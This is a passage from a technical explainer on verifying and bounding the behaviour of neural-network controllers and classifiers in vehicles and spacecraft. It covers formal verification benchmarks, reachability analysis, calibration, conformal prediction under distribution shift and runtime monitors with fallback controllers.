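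| | 10 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each type | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 100 million hours |
| Surprises in 100,000 test hours | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different types seen | 10 | About 100 |
| Types seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 100 |
| Surprises left after fixing every type seen | About one in 22 million hours | About one in 1,000 hours |

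Fixing every surprise almost completely solves the problem for the vehicle with 10 types, but achieves almost nothing for the other. The developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which vehicle is more like the real one. The estimate is close to zero for the vehicle with 10 types. For the other, it is 100 ÷ 100,000, or one new type per 1,000 hours.

Real surprises probably fall between these extremes, with some common types and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose the chance of a new type halves each time the amount of testing quadruples. If that chance is 0.4% after 10,000 flights, a developer would need about 16 trillion flights to reduce it to 10⁻⁷.

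Koopman's argument is strongest if the system handles new situations badly. But a system can handle a new situation correctly. For example, a car can brake for any object moving towards its lane without identifying it. The developer can estimate how often new situations will cause failures by checking how the system handled the 40 situations that occurred only once, provided that nobody had trained it on them beforehand. If it failed in four, then about 4 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04% of future flights will involve a new situation that it handles incorrectly. Fixing those four cases doesn't by itself lower the estimate, because the estimate is for situations that are not yet in the log.

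## Which performance bounds can be proved for every input in a region?

Formal verification can sometimes prove that a network never fails on a stated set of inputs, which neither a search nor a random sample can do. A program uses the network's weights to prove that the output stays within a limit for every input in the set, including those between test points.

A network with one input x and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how this works. For x between 0 and 1, it computes

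y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The second neuron is off up to x = 0.5, so y equals x there. Above x = 0.5, both neurons are on and y stays at 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5.

Interval arithmetic finds limits on y without trying any particular x. It replaces each number with a range and works out the lowest and highest result of every operation. The first neuron's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5]. The lowest difference these ranges allow is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1, so y lies in [−0.5, 1]. These limits are correct, but they are three times as far apart as the true ones.

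The excess arises because the method treats the two neurons as independent. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second. Specialists call this the dependency problem.

Splitting the input range reduces the excess. For x between 0 and 0.5, the second neuron is off and the result is exact, [0, 0.5]. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron gives [0.5, 1] and the second gives [0, 0.5], so y lies in [0, 1]. Together the two halves give [0, 1], which is narrower than before but still twice as wide as the true range. To prove that y never exceeds 0.51, the program would have to cut the upper half into 50 pieces. With several inputs, the number of pieces multiplies, as in a grid of tests.

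### Lines, branches and counterexamples

A program can avoid most of this splitting by keeping track of how each neuron depends on x. One method, linear relaxation, encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. The first neuron is always on here, so its output is exactly x. The second switches at x = 0.5, but its output always lies between x − 0.5 and 0.5x. Subtracting these lines from x shows that y is at most 0.5 and at least 0.5x, which is never below 0. The program therefore finds the exact range of y, from 0 to 0.5, without splitting.

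A good choice of line helped here. The second neuron's output is also never below 0, but using 0 as the lower line would only show that y is at most x, which can be as large as 1. In larger networks, every neuron that might be on or off leaves some slack between its two lines, and the slack builds up from layer to layer.

If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the program can use branch and bound. It picks an undecided neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. The neuron is linear in each case, so the limits get tighter. The program drops any case in which the requirement clearly holds and splits the others again. For a ReLU network this always gives an answer eventually, because the network reduces to a single linear formula in each case once every neuron is decided, but n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

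A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks a requirement by searching for an input that violates it. To check that y never exceeds 0.6, an engineer gives the solver the network's equations, the range of x and the condition y > 0.6. Since y is at most 0.5 when the second neuron is off and exactly 0.5 when it is on, no input in the range meets the condition, and the requirement holds. If the solver had found such an input, the engineer could have run it through the network as a counterexample.

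### The collision-avoidance networks

The 45 ACAS Xu networks became the standard test for these methods. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, and together they replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB with less than 3 MB of weights. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier specialised tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They also prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer in the worst case as the network grows.

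Three hundred neurons, each either on or off, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of them by delaying when it splits a neuron into separate on and off cases. It starts with trial values that may violate some of the network's equations, then fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron only after fixing its values five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was enough to settle the rest.

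The researchers checked ten properties. For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved that the network never reports "clear of conflict" in a defined region where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The proof attempt was useful because it exposed a badly written requirement.

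Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove one property for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four others. At an annual verification competition in 2026, three programs solved all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen programs from eleven teams. Eight teams entered the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets, counting a problem as solved if the program proves the property or finds a counterexample.

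| Problem set | Weights and biases | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
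| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Verifiers solved every VGG-16 problem partly because some of those problems change only one pixel. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer weights, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The share of problems solved also depends on how each set's proposers chose the problems. For example, the α,β-CROWN team left images that a basic method could already verify out of the set with 100 classes.

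The share of all test images for which a proof exists is more informative. Ladner and colleagues report it for classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One classifier labels 83.5% of unaltered small photographs correctly. When every pixel may change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct for all permitted changes on 66.0% of the images, and was still undecided after 1,000 seconds on 6.6%. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design labels 57.2% of the unaltered images correctly, and proofs exist for 35.5% of all images. The adversarially trained classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under changes of that size, but this was tested only against known attacks. An engineer who requires a proof currently has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

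### Can engineers trust the verifier?

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running it through the network. But a proof may consist of thousands of settled cases, so the engineer has to trust the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen programs returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An early prototype had 955 such results, while α,β-CROWN had one, alongside 3,164 correct results.

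Such mistakes can also go unnoticed. A program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while no other program proved more than 123. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set of properties, had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a program that wrongly answered "proved" every time could still get a perfect score. ACT returned ten incorrect results on other sets, so an engineer would want a second verifier to confirm its 200 proofs before relying on them.

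Rounding is another source of doubt. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the installed network computes with a limited number of digits. An output proved to be just below a limit could therefore be just above it on the flight computer. The engineer can allow for this by proving a limit that is stricter than the required one by more than the possible rounding error. A more general remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

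### A bound on commands is not a bound on the flight

For ACAS Xu, Reluplex proved that the network does not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. It didn't prove that the two aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how quickly the network's aircraft turns, what the other one does and what the network advises a few seconds later. Proving a limit on the outcome requires analysing the network together with the vehicle's equations of motion, which is called closed-loop reachability analysis.

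The dependency problem is much worse here, because errors in the limits feed back into the next step. Suppose a controller removes half of the position error e at every step, so that the new error is e − 0.5e. If the error starts within ±1 m, it is at most 1 mm in either direction after ten steps. Interval arithmetic puts e in [−1, 1] and the correction in [−0.5, 0.5]. If it treats them as independent, the new error lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. The range grows by half at each step and reaches about ±58 m after ten, which is correct but too wide to show that the controller works.

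Analysts can sometimes prove that a vehicle stays safe without following its flight step by step. If they can show that every state in some safe set leads to another state in the same set, a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it. One of the competition's problem sets covers proofs of this kind for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. The best verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. This approach suits a vehicle that only has to stay somewhere safe. A rendezvous controller also has to bring the vehicle to its target with a small enough error, so the analyst needs a bound on where each flight ends.

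### Following a whole region to the target

Evans and Armellin calculate such limits for their rendezvous controller. They first substitute the network's output for the thrust direction in the equations of motion, so that the starting state determines the entire flight.

Evans and Armellin let the starting position vary by an unspecified displacement and carry a polynomial in that displacement through the whole simulation, whereas an ordinary simulation follows one starting point. Each addition, multiplication or sine then operates on polynomials and drops terms above fourth order. The result is a Taylor polynomial that gives the final state for any small displacement. With two position coordinates, each polynomial has only 15 coefficients. The dependency problem is far milder than with plain intervals, because the polynomial records how each quantity depends on the starting point.

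Different starting points lead to different flight times, so comparing all flights at the same moment would be misleading. Evans and Armellin compare them at an event, which for the rendezvous is the moment of closest approach. They write the time of the event as another polynomial in the displacement. For example, if a lander descends at 10 m/s, starting 50 m higher delays its arrival at a given altitude by 5 seconds. Substituting the polynomial for time into the first polynomial gives an event map, which takes a starting displacement directly to the state at the event.

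A Taylor polynomial is accurate only near its expansion point. When the estimated error exceeds a tolerance, the program splits the region in half along the coordinate that contributes most to the error and calculates a new polynomial for each half. With fourth-order polynomials, each halving reduces the error bound by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

In the last step, the program finds limits for each polynomial. It scales the coordinates so that each runs from −1 to 1. A term such as 0.3u then lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and adding the ranges of all the terms gives a range for the whole polynomial. The program then widens this range by the estimated error.

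### The rendezvous result

Evans and Armellin let the starting position vary by ±55 m in one direction and ±150 m in the other. They measure each arrival by

q = ½ × [(d ÷ 5 m)² + (v ÷ 0.01 m/s)²]

where d is the remaining distance and v the remaining relative speed at the closest approach. They accept a subdomain if q is at most 1 throughout. The program divided the region into 35 subdomains, of which 5 were unacceptable. These are small and lie along one edge, so Evans and Armellin assess 92.2% of the region as safe.

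An engineer should read the formula for q before using that percentage. The intended limits are 5 m and 0.01 m/s, but q is only 1 when the speed is zero and the distance is 7.1 m. A subdomain assessed as safe could therefore include arrivals 2 m outside the position tolerance. Requiring q to be at most 0.5 would guarantee both limits separately. The unacceptable subdomains also provide a usable bound, because q never exceeds 2.33 anywhere in the region. No start in the region therefore leaves the spacecraft more than about 10.8 m from the target at its closest approach. If the docking system can tolerate that distance, the whole region may be acceptable.

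### The flight to Mars

In Evans and Armellin's second case, a larger network with about 17,000 weights and biases steers a spacecraft from Earth to Mars for 1,114 days. The quantity of interest is the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars when it arrives at a distance of 577,000 km, where the planet's gravity begins to dominate. To set a limit, they simulated 10,000 optimal flights and added 10% to the highest arrival speed, 296.25 m/s, which gives about 326 m/s. The starting position could vary by up to 125,000 km in two directions and 25,000 km in the third. The program needed 478 subdomains.

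The controller performed well when the spacecraft was displaced from its nominal starting point in some directions, but badly in others. In the bad directions, the unsafe subdomains reach the nominal starting point, so Evans and Armellin warn that even an infinitesimal displacement puts the spacecraft in an unsafe region. They suggest that the controller may need retraining.

The warning is too strong. The safe subdomains on the other side also touch the nominal point, so the analysis of those subdomains shows that the nominal flight meets the limit. The arrival speed changes smoothly with the starting position, so a flight that starts very slightly off course arrives at nearly the same speed and also meets the limit, unless the nominal flight is exactly at the limit. The program labels a whole subdomain unsafe if its upper bound on arrival speed is too high, even if only flights from the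 farthest corner exceed the limit. Splitting the subdomains around the nominal point further would show how much displacement the controller tolerates.

### How firm are these limits?

A subdomain may also be labelled unsafe when every start in it is acceptable. Suppose q is 0.7 + 0.3u − 0.2u² in some subdomain. Adding the ranges of the terms gives an upper limit of 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the subdomain fails. But q peaks at 0.81, when u = 0.75, so every start is acceptable. To check a failed subdomain, the engineer can simulate some flights from it. A single bad arrival confirms the problem. If there are none, it is worth splitting the subdomain and calculating again.

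Underestimating the error of the polynomials would be more serious, because the limits would then not be safe. Evans and Armellin add up the sizes of the coefficients of each order, fit an exponential curve to the sums and extend it to the fifth order, the first one they left out. If the sums for the first four orders were 8, 4, 2 and 1, the curve would give 0.5 for the fifth. They call this value an upper bound, but later orders would add 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so the total could be 1, twice the estimate. The later coefficients also may not follow the curve.

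This matters to an authority that asks for a proof, but hardly to an engineer comparing two controllers, since a few simulated flights per subdomain would expose a badly wrong polynomial. Makino and Berz, whose work Evans and Armellin cite, developed stricter simulations, which carry a guaranteed range for the error through every step but need more computation.

The analysis keeps the starting velocity fixed. This is a large omission because the flight lasts more than three hours, and over that time an uncorrected velocity error of 0.01 m/s would produce a position error of about 120 m. Including the two velocity components would raise the number of coefficients in each polynomial from 15 to 70. The analysis also assumes that the thruster always delivers its nominal force and that the network always receives the spacecraft's true state.

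Finally, the network has to be smooth, so Evans and Armellin chose sine activation functions. A Taylor polynomial can't follow the sudden change of slope where a ReLU neuron switches, and it is even less suited to the descent controller that Raz and colleagues tested, whose commands jump. For ReLU networks, an analyst would use branch and bound or SMT instead. Developers should consider this when choosing an activation function, because the choice partly determines which proofs are possible later.

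### The European Space Agency's version

Origer, Izzo and colleagues at ESA had published a closely related method two years earlier, in *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (2024). They also carry polynomials through a simulation and project them onto an event. They apply the method to three small networks: one steers a spacecraft to another planet, one lands a spacecraft on the asteroid Psyche, and one flies a racing drone through a square gate. For the landing, the event is reaching an altitude of 1 km above the asteroid's very irregular surface. They trained another network, with only 56 weights and biases, to represent this 1 km boundary.

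They consider a different kind of requirement, for example that the lander's relative speed at 1 km be no more than 15 m/s in at least 95% of cases if the spacecraft's mass is uncertain by 5%. They therefore calculate the distribution of arrivals from a distribution of starting conditions, beginning with the mean and spread of the arrivals. Suppose the mean speed were 12 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. By Cantelli's inequality, at least 95% of any distribution lies below the mean plus 4.36 standard deviations. Here that is 14.2 m/s, so the lander would meet the requirement.

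Origer and colleagues estimate how far from the nominal flight the polynomial series converges and stay within that distance, rather than splitting the region. This is no more rigorous than the fitted curve, because they have to estimate the distance from a limited number of terms. Convergence also means only that the error approaches zero as terms are added. It does not bound the error for the terms they kept.

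They concede that Monte Carlo simulation can produce the same results, but argue that it may not be enough for certification. That is doubtful for their own example, since 59 random flights without a failure would support the 95% requirement with 95% confidence. Evans and Armellin's version has a clearer advantage because it deals with the worst case in each part of the region, which random flights can't do. The polynomials are also useful during design, since their coefficients show which starting errors affect the arrival most.

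### Writing down "pedestrian"

All these proofs need a mathematical description of the permitted inputs and of the correct output. For ACAS Xu, five numeric ranges describe the inputs. Nobody has a similar description of every image that contains a pedestrian or a runway, so researchers prove narrower claims.

The usual substitute is the set of images made by changing each pixel of a labelled photograph by up to a small amount. This set is huge, but it includes almost none of the images that the camera would take a moment later. If the aircraft moves slightly, a pixel at the edge of the runway can change from dark asphalt to white paint, which is far more than 2 or 8 levels. One problem set in the 2026 competition represents camera movement directly, using a detailed three-dimensional model of a room. The best verifiers solved 99% of its problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a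 hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°.

Another substitute is a network that generates images. In one problem set, the network produces a camera view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers: the vehicle's distance and four that control the surroundings. A verifier can then cover every combination of these numbers within some range, and the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply in rain if the generator never produces rain. In this set, the network that estimates the distance was trained together with the generator, so a proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other. Somebody still has to compare samples of the generated images with real ones.

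Even for the rendezvous controller, which takes four numbers as input and has an easily defined correct arrival, a proof applies only to the equations of motion that the analyst wrote down. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations assume a perfectly circular orbit and leave out air drag. The analyst can add a known uncertainty as another variable, such as a thruster that delivers between 95% and 105% of its nominal force. The proof would not cover a thruster that sticks after two hours unless someone had included that failure.

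## What can be done about uncertainty that was never modelled?

Unmodelled uncertainty is variation or error in the real system that neither the data nor the simulation represents, such as a thruster fault that the analyst left out. Monte Carlo campaigns and proofs can both miss it. Suppose an automated car has to stop within 43 m from a speed of 20 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m. The engineers give the speed a standard deviation of 1% and the deceleration one of 2%, and draw the two independently. The simulated stopping distances have a standard deviation of 1.1 m, and 99.6% of the runs meet the requirement.

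The campaign would report the same 99.6% in all of these situations:

| What the model gets wrong | Example | Real cars that stop within 43 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 99.6% |
| A distribution | Deceleration varies by 4%, not 2% | 95% |
| A correlation | Cars going downhill are faster and also brake less well (correlation −0.8) | 97.6% |
| An equation | The brakes take 0.3 s to respond, which adds 6 m | 0.4% |
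| A missing variable | Ice reduces the deceleration to 1 m/s² | None, since they need about 200 m |

Running more simulations doesn't help. Ten thousand runs would put the average stopping distance at 40 m, give or take 2 cm, even if slow brakes that the simulation left out made the real average 46 m.

Specialists also distinguish random variation (aleatoric uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives a dice roll and a noisy measurement as examples of random variation, and attributes lack of knowledge to too little training data. It also mentions the risk that the chosen class of model is wrong. More data can reduce lack of knowledge but not random variation.

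Mixing random variation with fixed but unknown values in one campaign gives misleading results. Suppose the engineers know only that the brakes respond within 0.3 s, and draw a different delay for every run. Half of the runs will then meet the requirement. But if every car has the same brakes, the real share could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.6%, depending on their actual delay, which nobody has measured. Engineers could see this by running a separate campaign for each plausible delay, much as NASA runs separate campaigns for heavy and light rockets.

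### What a network reports about its own uncertainty

A classifier turns its scores into percentages that add up to 100, so scores of 4 for "runway" and 0 for "road" become 98% and 2%. A network is calibrated if it is right on 98% of the images to which it assigns 98%, and likewise at other confidence levels. Training does not ensure calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

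Developers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant, the temperature, chosen to fit the validation set. A temperature of 2 lowers the 98% to 88% and leaves the label unchanged. But a well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If one panel in 1,000 is damaged, a detector that reports a 0.1% chance of damage for every panel is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish damaged panels from intact ones.

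The uncertainty a network reports with its prediction mostly describes random variation. To estimate lack of knowledge, developers can train an ensemble, which is a set of networks with different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions disagree. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a runway as 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 m, which gives a standard deviation of 14 m, and each also reports a standard deviation of 10 m for camera noise. The combined standard deviation is √(14² + 10²) = 17 m. A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution and makes many predictions, each with weights drawn from those distributions. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by switching off random neurons during each prediction.

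Disagreement between networks is an unreliable warning, because networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake. If all the training images show runways 45 m wide, five networks can agree on the wrong distance to a runway 30 m wide.

### Confidence under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several of these methods on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked well on slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose considerably as the distortion increased. Ensembles were the most robust to distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Most methods still gave high confidence when digit classifiers received images from a dataset with no digits.

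Later results for temperature scaling are similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers of satellite images under simulated cloud. For one classifier, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.400 on average before temperature scaling and by 0.403 after it. The developer sets the temperature using clear images, so it contains no information about cloud. Ensembles helped only partly.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports on 420 models trained for eight tasks and tested under real changes, such as a new hospital scanner. Using an ensemble or starting from a large pretrained network improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted images. For a single network, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data helped most. Improving calibration under shift often made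 it worse on ordinary images, so developers have to decide which matters more.

An ensemble of five also needs about five times the computation, which may be too much for an onboard computer. A less demanding variant shares most of the weights among its members. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), the members of such an ensemble made nearly identical predictions, and calibration improved only slightly.

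### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a limit around a network's output by using measured errors instead of relying on its stated confidence. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard procedure. For a network that estimates the distance to a runway, it goes like this:

1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training, and record the size of the error on each.
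2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For intervals that should contain the true distance 90% of the time, take the error at position (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900, rounding up if necessary.
4. Add this error to each new estimate, and subtract it, to get the interval.

If the 900th smallest error is 12 m and the network outputs 1,000 m, the interval runs from 988 to 1,012 m. The 999 sorted errors divide the scale into 1,000 gaps, and the error on a new image from the same distribution is equally likely to fall into any of them. Nine hundred of the gaps lie below the 900th error, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing the true distance. This works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the intervals are wide if the network is bad.

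The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the distribution of the hit rate (the share of intervals that contain the true value) for a single set. With 999 images, the hit rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and about one set in 20 gives a hit rate below 88.4%. An engineer can get 95% confidence in a hit rate of at least 90% by taking roughly the 915th smallest error instead.

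The hit rate is also an average over images, so it can hide a rare condition, such as fog, in which every interval is wrong. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the hit rate for each individual input without further assumptions. An engineer can calibrate separately for fog if there are enough labelled foggy images.

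### Intervals outside the calibration data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including jet-engine wear and the strength of concrete. All intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Under mild shift, the training data included some examples from the whole range. Under severe shift, the models were tested on conditions beyond the training range, a new type of engine fault or a sensor's first winter.

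| Method | Ordinary test data | Mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Standard conformal prediction, with decision trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |

For buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, the standard conformal intervals contained the true heating load only 3% of the time. The decision trees kept predicting the value for the largest glazing area in that data, and the conformal step widened the intervals by an amount measured on data where the predictions were good. These experiments used small networks and tables of numbers, so the figures don't transfer directly to a camera network, but the causes would apply there too.

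Very wide intervals do not solve the problem. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one statistical model's intervals contained 100% of the true values but were twice as wide as the entire range of those values. The ensemble's intervals contained only 60% of the true values, but they still tended to be wider where the errors were larger. An engineer could therefore use them to decide which cases to check first, but not as a tolerance.

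Researchers have extended conformal prediction to allow for shift, but each extension assumes something about the shift. Weighted conformal prediction applies importance weighting to the calibration errors, so it needs some calibration cases like the new one, and the relation between input and label must stay the same. In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, it gave no finite interval for 85% of the cases under severe shift, which is usually the right response. On the few concrete samples for which it gave a finite interval, its hit rate was 67%.

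A simpler extension assumes a limit ρ on how much the shift can change the probability of any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the guaranteed hit rate then falls by at most ρ. If ρ is 5%, calibrating for 95% still guarantees 90%. But if a fifth of the images in operation show snow and no calibration image does, ρ is at least 20%. The engineer would then have to calibrate for at least 110% to guarantee 90%, which is impossible.

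*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead limits how far the shift can move the data. In its tests on distorted photographs, standard conformal prediction failed under every shift. The most robust alternative kept its guarantee at the two lowest severity levels, and all methods got worse as the distortion increased. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recalibrate on unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the network's predictions as labels. They assume a limit on how much the images within each class have changed.

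These methods are useful when an engineer can defend the assumed limit, as with a camera whose lens yellows at a known rate. They can't supply a limit for a change that nobody has thought of. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that control loops add another difficulty. If a controller uses the intervals to keep a wider distance from obstacles, the vehicle goes to different places, where the old calibration errors may no longer apply.

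### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can check whether an input resembles the training data before the system acts on the output. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a monitor that raises a warning if an image produces a combination of on and off neurons unlike any recorded during training. Engineers used a proprietary version of the toolbox to assess a highway-driving component developed by Audi.

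No such monitor can detect a change in the correct answer if the inputs still look ordinary. In one of Lawal and colleagues' datasets, from a low-cost air-quality sensor, the training readings were taken before December. In the following months, no input had more than 1.6% of its readings outside the earlier range. But winter conditions and sensor ageing had changed how the readings related to the true carbon monoxide level, and one model's 95% intervals contained the true level only about 70% of the time.

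False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one ordinary image in 1,000 raises 36 false alarms an hour. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor detects 95% of those, only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Waiting for three alarms in a row removes many false ones but delays the response by 0.2 seconds. Uber's software in Tempe suppressed braking for one second, also to reduce the effect of false alarms.

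### Switching to a simpler controller

The monitor also needs a fallback controller to switch to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which the learned controller commands the vehicle only while the monitor can show that this is safe. Otherwise, a simpler, verified controller takes over. The fallback doesn't have to complete the mission, so a spacecraft's might only stop the approach.

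The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. Take the 30 kg spacecraft with a 2.5-millinewton thruster, approaching its target at 0.1 m/s. Ignoring orbital effects, the thruster needs 20 minutes and 60 m to stop it. For speed v, deceleration a and a delay τ before the thrust begins, the monitor should switch when

distance to target ≤ v × τ + v² ÷ (2a) + margin

With a delay of 30 seconds, this means switching at 63 m plus the margin. A monitor that switched only when the spacecraft was 5 m away would be too late, even if it detected the danger reliably. If the thruster delivers only 80% of its nominal force, the distance rises to 78 m, so the margin has to cover errors in the fallback's model. The fallback may also depend on the same position sensor as the network, so a faulty reading can make both fail.

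Every false alarm interrupts an approach and wastes fuel. Some guardrails therefore adjust the network's command instead of replacing the controller. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that finds the permitted command closest to the network's command. This interferes less with the mission, but it requires access to the low-level commands and a mathematical description of the limits.

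### A network in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues also tested a network on a CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a shoebox. The network chose where the satellite should point, and had to keep a sensor within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° away from the Sun.

The team first ran thousands of simulations with simple equations of motion. It then ran ten tests with the network on the spacecraft's processor and eight that also included a copy of the attitude control board. In the processor tests, the team found that the network sent commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between manoeuvres. It also found an error in how the software calculated the commanded directions.

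In orbit, the satellite stayed clear of the Sun as required. For most of the test, the attitude differed from the simulated one by less than about 5°, with the largest differences just after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. One flight is weak evidence for this, and they ran the comparison simulations after the flight, using its actual starting conditions, which an engineer planning a flight doesn't know exactly.

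The researchers also used the flight data to evaluate a monitor that estimates, from the activity of the network's neurons, whether the network will meet both pointing requirements. At about 1,250 seconds, the satellite stopped meeting the 30° requirement because it had to turn away from the Sun. The monitor's estimate had begun to fall nearly six minutes earlier, at about 900 seconds, which would leave plenty of time to switch controllers. But the monitor had been trained on simulations of similar situations, and its separate score for unfamiliar conditions stayed low. The test therefore doesn't show that the monitor can detect something unmodelled, only that it can predict a known kind of conflict. It also doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of the guardrails to a later paper.

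### Habits that address model error

Comparing simulations with hardware is the most direct way to find a wrong equation. If one real braking test ended at 46 m, the result would be more than five standard deviations from the simulated average. Engineers would learn more from that test than from another 10,000 simulated runs, although they would still have to find the cause of the difference. The comparison covers only the conditions tested, so even a hundred stops on a dry road would not show whether the simulation is right for ice.

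Engineers also widen the dispersions in case the real variation is larger than they think. This protects against a distribution that is too narrow and, to some extent, against a missing correlation. It protects poorly against a missing effect that always acts in the same direction. Doubling both dispersions for the car would raise the distance within which 99.6% of runs stop from 43 to 46 m, but a car with slow brakes takes 46 m to stop on average. Adding a range of delays to the simulation would be better, but somebody has to suspect a delay first.

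A margin protects against errors even when the engineer doesn't know their cause. A further 10 m of clear road covers any combination of errors that adds less than 10 m to the stopping distance, though no practical margin covers an icy road on which stopping takes 200 m. In a linear control loop, the phase margin protects against lag in the same way. A margin of 45° (0.785 radians) at a frequency of 2 radians per second absorbs an extra delay of 0.785 ÷ 2 = 0.39 seconds. For a network, an engineer can increase the delay in simulation until the controller fails and record the largest delay it tolerated. The Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group lists more general replacements, such as reachability and online monitors, but in 2024 it described them as still under development.

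In a staged release, developers begin where an error does little harm and extend the conditions step by step. At 10 m/s, for example, the car should stop in 10 m. With slow brakes it would take 13 m, and a test driver on an empty track would notice this before the car drove at full speed. A staged release can reveal any kind of error, including a missing variable, if the error shows up in the conditions of the current stage. A record of failure-free trips and a low Good–Turing estimate apply only to the conditions of those trips. In Lawal and colleagues' air-quality data, the intervals worked well on held-out readings from before December, but that result gave no indication of what would happen in winter.

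## What evidence do engineers and regulators accept instead of a full characterisation?

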